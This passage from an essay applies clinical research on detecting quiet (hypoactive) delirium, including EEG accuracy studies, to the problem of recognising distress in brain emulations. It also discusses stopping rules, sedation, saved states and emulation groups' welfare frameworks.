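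The test also cannot be used on some patients. *Investigation into detection and treatment rates of hyperactive and hypoactive delirium* (Kudsk-Iversen, Wong and colleagues, 2012) could include only patients who were not deeply sedated and were able to comply with the assessment. An emulation with no working output could not be tested either, because it would be unable to comply.

### How often staff miss quiet patients

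Without a reliable screening tool, staff may miss up to two thirds of delirium in intensive care, according to *Perceptions, attitudes, and current practices regards delirium in China*. *Nu-DESC DK* reports up to 84% for daily clinical routine. Neither figure is specific to the hypoactive (quiet) form.

Lin and colleagues note that studies in Japan and elsewhere have found delirium in 15 to 53% of older orthopaedic patients, but a Japanese national registry records it in only 0.2% of surgical cases. The two groups differ, but this can hardly explain the whole gap. Of the patients with a recorded diagnosis, 88% needed antipsychotic drugs, which suggests that doctors mostly recorded severe or agitated cases.

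Researchers interviewed nurses in Chongqing for *Barriers and Facilitators to Delirium Management Among ICU Nurses*. Thirteen said agitated delirium was comparatively easy to recognise, while eight said staff could miss the quiet form unless they deliberately started a conversation. Engineers who only watched an emulation's activity on a screen, without talking to it, could similarly miss a quiet delirium-like state.

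More training might not be enough to stop doctors from missing quiet delirium in intensive care. Gibbison and Pufulete (2025), in *The reasons hypoactive delirium is often overlooked*, agree that doctors often miss it, but say their evidence does not support CAM-ICU training as the most important way to improve detection.

### Detecting delirium with an EEG

An EEG needs no cooperation from the patient. Several recent devices record from a few electrodes for a few minutes and check for changes such as slow waves. Researchers often summarise a device's accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with delirium has a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

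| Recording | Patients | Delirious | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, 2019 | 48 | 9 | 0.91 | *Bedside EEG for rapid diagnosis of delirium* |
| After surgery, 2019 | 159 | 55 | 0.78 | *Bedside EEG for rapid diagnosis of delirium* |
| DeltaScan device, 2024 | Nearly 500 | About 140 | 0.71 | *Bedside EEG for rapid diagnosis of delirium* |
| Patients seen by psychiatrists, 2025 | 58 | 20 | 0.87–0.91 | *Bedside EEG for rapid diagnosis of delirium* |
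| Spinal surgery, 2026 | 47 | 7 | 0.74 | Lin and colleagues |

The highest scores come from small studies. *Point-of-Care EEG for Non-Convulsive Seizure and Status Epilepticus*, a 2026 review, cites the emergency department result as evidence that EEG slowing "reliably distinguishes" delirium. But EEG detected eight of the nine delirious patients in the emergency department study, so one patient changes the detection rate by 11 percentage points.

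Studies can also make the task too easy by leaving out uncertain cases. *Predicting delirium in critically Ill COVID-19 patients using EEG-derived data* began with 139 patients who had an EEG and excluded 64 whose delirium was probable but unconfirmed, the patients for whom a doctor would most want a second opinion.

In Lin and colleagues' 2026 study, the EEG theta rhythm (4 to 8 cycles a second) was weaker during delirium, whereas most studies have found it stronger. As a test for delirium, it scored only 0.53. The team also examined 45 narrow frequencies, and the best, at 23 cycles a second, scored 0.74. With only seven delirious patients, about two of the 45 frequencies would separate the groups that well by chance. The team also chose and tested the cut-off values on the same patients, and calls the analysis exploratory. If the EEG signs of delirium can differ this much between groups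 of patients, nobody should assume that they will be the same in an emulation.

DeltaScan was better at detecting acute encephalopathy, with a score of 0.86, than delirium. This makes sense if an EEG mainly shows that something is disturbing the brain and reveals less about the resulting mental state. An abnormal recording from an emulation would be a good reason to look for a fault, but it would not show whether the emulation was frightened.

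*Bedside EEG for rapid diagnosis of delirium* acknowledges that scores from its authors' own method can overlap widely between delirious and other patients, and recommends recording each person's normal score in advance. The admission is more credible because one author has patents pending on such technology.

To use these results, engineers would have to calculate the voltages that an emulation's activity would produce on a scalp. Scalp voltages come mainly from currents flowing along many neurons at once, so the calculation requires the neurons' shapes and positions. A model that treats each neuron as a single point would need a further approximation. The engineers could read every neuron directly instead, but nobody has recorded every neuron in a delirious person, so they would have nothing to compare the readings with.

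They would also have to measure rhythms in the emulation's own time. Lin and colleagues recorded each patient for about six minutes. If an emulation ran 300 times slower than a living brain, the same recording would take 30 hours.

### The missing baseline

A structural scan shows how a brain is wired but not how it normally behaved. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that researchers very rarely have both kinds of data from one individual. They expect single-cell recordings to cover only a limited part of larger brains for the foreseeable future.

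Without such a record, an emulation's EEG could look normal for people in general but be much too slow for this person. Engel and Romano's patients with unusually fast rhythms show that this can happen. The remedy is to record the volunteer's EEG and test their attention before the scan, on several days and at different times of day. Linssen and Koene similarly propose comparing an emulation's test results with those of the original. If the original had dyslexia, for example, they would expect the emulation to have it too.

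Comparing an emulation with recordings of the person's brain could fail to reveal delirium if the first volunteers are dying. Delirium is common in the last days of life, so a recording made then might show a brain that was already confused, and an equally confused emulation would count as accurate. The recordings would need to start months earlier, while the person was well enough.

Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first tests directly after the upload, before the person's goals and view of themselves have time to change. But temporary confusion may also be most likely then. After electroconvulsive therapy, which treats depression by causing a brief seizure, patients' EEG scores took two to three hours to return to normal. A team that tested an emulation only once, immediately after starting it, could mistake temporary confusion for a permanent fault.

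### When an emulation is silent

An emulation that does not respond might have no experience at all. It might instead be in a state like hypoactive delirium, which patients who remember it have found just as distressing as the agitated form. Or it might be clear-headed but have a broken connection to its voice and body.

The extreme cases should be easy to recognise. If no neurons are firing, or all of them are firing together, the emulation has probably failed completely. Slow but organised activity is harder to interpret, because it occurs in both confused and comatose patients.

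One of the tests Linssen and Koene propose is to stimulate the emulation and measure how complex its response is. Another approach comes from research on brain injury. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported on 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands. When researchers asked them to imagine an action, such as opening and closing a hand, brain recordings showed that 60 of them were following the instruction.

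A team could try the same with a silent emulation by watching the simulated regions that control movement. A clear response would be strong evidence of awareness, but a failure would be much weaker evidence against it, because the task requires understanding an instruction and concentrating on it for some time, which delirious people find difficult.

### Emulated animals

Researchers will probably emulate mice before people, and mice can't report how they feel. *Bedside EEG for rapid diagnosis of delirium* describes some partial substitutes for self-report. Rats given scopolamine became more active and rats given a bacterial toxin became less active, but both groups did worse on tests of attention and had slower EEGs. Old mice given the toxin moved too little for most behavioural tests, but their EEGs still slowed.

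A simulated EEG and a simple attention task might reveal a disturbed mouse emulation even if it hardly moved, but neither would show that the mouse was afraid. Researchers could also look for freezing or attempts to escape as signs of fear, but only if the emulation had a proper body.

### Assuming that an emulation is like its original

Because of this uncertainty, Sandberg recommends that researchers assume any emulation could have the same mental properties as its original, according to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*. For example, if pinching a mouse's tail would be cruel, they should not pinch the emulated mouse's tail. He told Live Science that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, so it is "better safe than sorry".

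The rule is sensible for accurate emulations but incomplete for faulty ones. The original may have been calm and healthy, so assuming that the emulation has the same mental properties would not reveal that it was delirious. A better rule would compare the emulation with its original under the same disturbance. For example, a faulty mouse emulation could be compared with a real mouse given scopolamine.

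The rule could also make it harder to stop an emulation. Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge, worries that a duty to keep disordered emulations running could leave researchers with many emulated "patients" who use up resources and have no realistic hope of a cure. But pausing an emulation and keeping its data is different from letting a patient die, because the emulation can resume later. If doctors could pause a delirious patient's illness until they had a treatment, they presumably would.

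### Short runs and stopping rules

A team could run each new version of an emulation only briefly and decide beforehand when to stop the run. The rule might be to pause the emulation if it said it was frightened, failed an attention test twice, or showed activity far outside its original's waking range. Deciding in advance matters because the team would be tempted to keep watching a confused emulation. Someone outside the team, or the software, could enforce the rule.

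An imperfect test can delay stopping a confused emulation, but repeating the test can catch what it missed. If each test detects 78% of confused emulations and its mistakes are independent, catching one takes 1.3 tests on average. At 47%, it takes 2.1. With hourly tests, most confused emulations would be stopped within about two hours. Assuming independence is too optimistic, though, because a quiet emulation that passes one test will probably pass the next for the same reason.

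Very short runs may miss fluctuation and some faults, which can take hours to appear, but they still leave time for fear, which can develop within seconds. A thousand one-minute runs also add up to almost 17 hours, and if waking up is disorienting, the emulation would go through that disorientation a thousand times.

### Testing parts and starting from sedation

Testing parts of the brain separately should catch many errors before anything can feel them. But settings that work in a small part may still fail in the whole, as the simulated rat cortex showed. It is also unclear how large a part can be before it might have experiences. Some people have lived conscious lives after surgeons removed or disconnected half of their brain, so testing half an emulated brain is not obviously harmless.

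Starting from a sedated state would let engineers check an emulation before it woke. They could imitate an anaesthetic by strengthening inhibition, compare the simulated EEG with recordings from anaesthetised people, and reduce the effect gradually. But a brain can pass through a stage of excitement under lighter sedation, and the simulated drug would act on receptors whose settings might be wrong. An anaesthetic that reliably quietens a healthy brain might only stop a faulty emulation from moving. Sedation also slows the EEG, so it could hide the slowing that engineers would look for as a sign of a delirium-like state.

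Intensive care units now tend to use less sedation. *Predicting ICU Delirium with a Regularized Logistic Regression Model* lists lighter sedation among the common ways to prevent delirium, along with early movement, protected sleep and visits from family.

### A calm setting

An emulation's surroundings are much easier to control than a hospital ward. Its builders could give it a familiar room, a regular cycle of day and night, and the same few visitors, and leave out alarms, needles and straps. If delirious patients' fear comes largely from their surroundings, this could prevent much distress.

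A calm setting would not correct the fault, and it depends on the emulation's senses working properly, since a quiet room would not comfort an emulation that saw the walls dissolve. Visitors would also have to match the emulation's speed. If it ran 300 times slower than a living brain, a one-minute greeting would take five hours to deliver, so visitors would probably have to record their messages. The calm could also make confusion harder to notice, because the emulation would have fewer chances to make mistakes.

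Andregg wrote that Eon Systems wanted to give its virtual fly "a rich environment, not just a test box". That seems a good aim for a healthy animal, which might suffer from having nothing to do, but a simpler environment might be kinder to a confused one.

### Returning to a saved state

If an emulation becomes distressed, its operators can stop it and restore a copy saved earlier, which would have no memory of the episode. But if they run the copy without finding the fault, it will probably become distressed again. If it has no random element and receives the same inputs, it will go through exactly the same states. Philosophers disagree about whether an exact repetition adds to the total suffering, but a team that could avoid the repetition has no good reason to assume it doesn't. The team should leave the copy stored until they have changed something.

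Linssen and Koene consider an emulation that asks its operator to end the simulation and destroy its backups, which they compare to euthanasia. A delirious emulation might be unable to make such a request, or might make it only because it believed the staff were poisoning it. Before the scan, the person being emulated could leave instructions about when to pause the emulation, how long to store it and who should decide. These would help, although few people can predict what they would want in a state they have never experienced.

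### What emulation groups say about validation and welfare

Groups working on emulation have written much more about accuracy than about distress. In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues call for stricter tests of accuracy but deliberately leave out ethics and consciousness, so they give no guidance on an emulation that seems to be suffering.

The Carboncopies Foundation goes somewhat further, arguing in its criticism of the virtual fly that emulations intended for uploading must reproduce internal thoughts, memory and "emotional valence" as well as outward behaviour. It also wants researchers to check the fly's internal activity when the fly is not performing a task. This might reveal a disturbance that a well-designed body would hide. The foundation's *Ethics Framework* asks who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing and calls for oversight that anticipates "failure modes",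 but its published summary does not mention distress or say when to stop a run.

*From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) lists the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection as an ethical issue, and says that judging whether a method avoids harm or suffering depends on one's philosophy of mind. Whether an emulation can feel anything does depend on that. If it can, existing tests could partly establish whether it is frightened, so that judgement depends less on philosophy.

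Linssen and Koene want regulations on minimum fidelity and clear liability for defects that arise during an upload. Their proposed tests cover memory, language, planning, social understanding and mystical experiences, but none of those they list measures fear or distress. An emulation could do reasonably well on these tests and still be miserable. It would take less than a minute to add the two questions about distress that McCartney and colleagues asked their patients.

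Eon Systems said in March 2026 that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads and would ask for outside comments. It does not appear to have published the framework by early December 2026. The framework may cover welfare, since Andregg has said that people who build this technology "have to care about the beings" they create. If it measures only how closely an emulation matches its original, a frightened emulation could count as a slightly inaccurate one.
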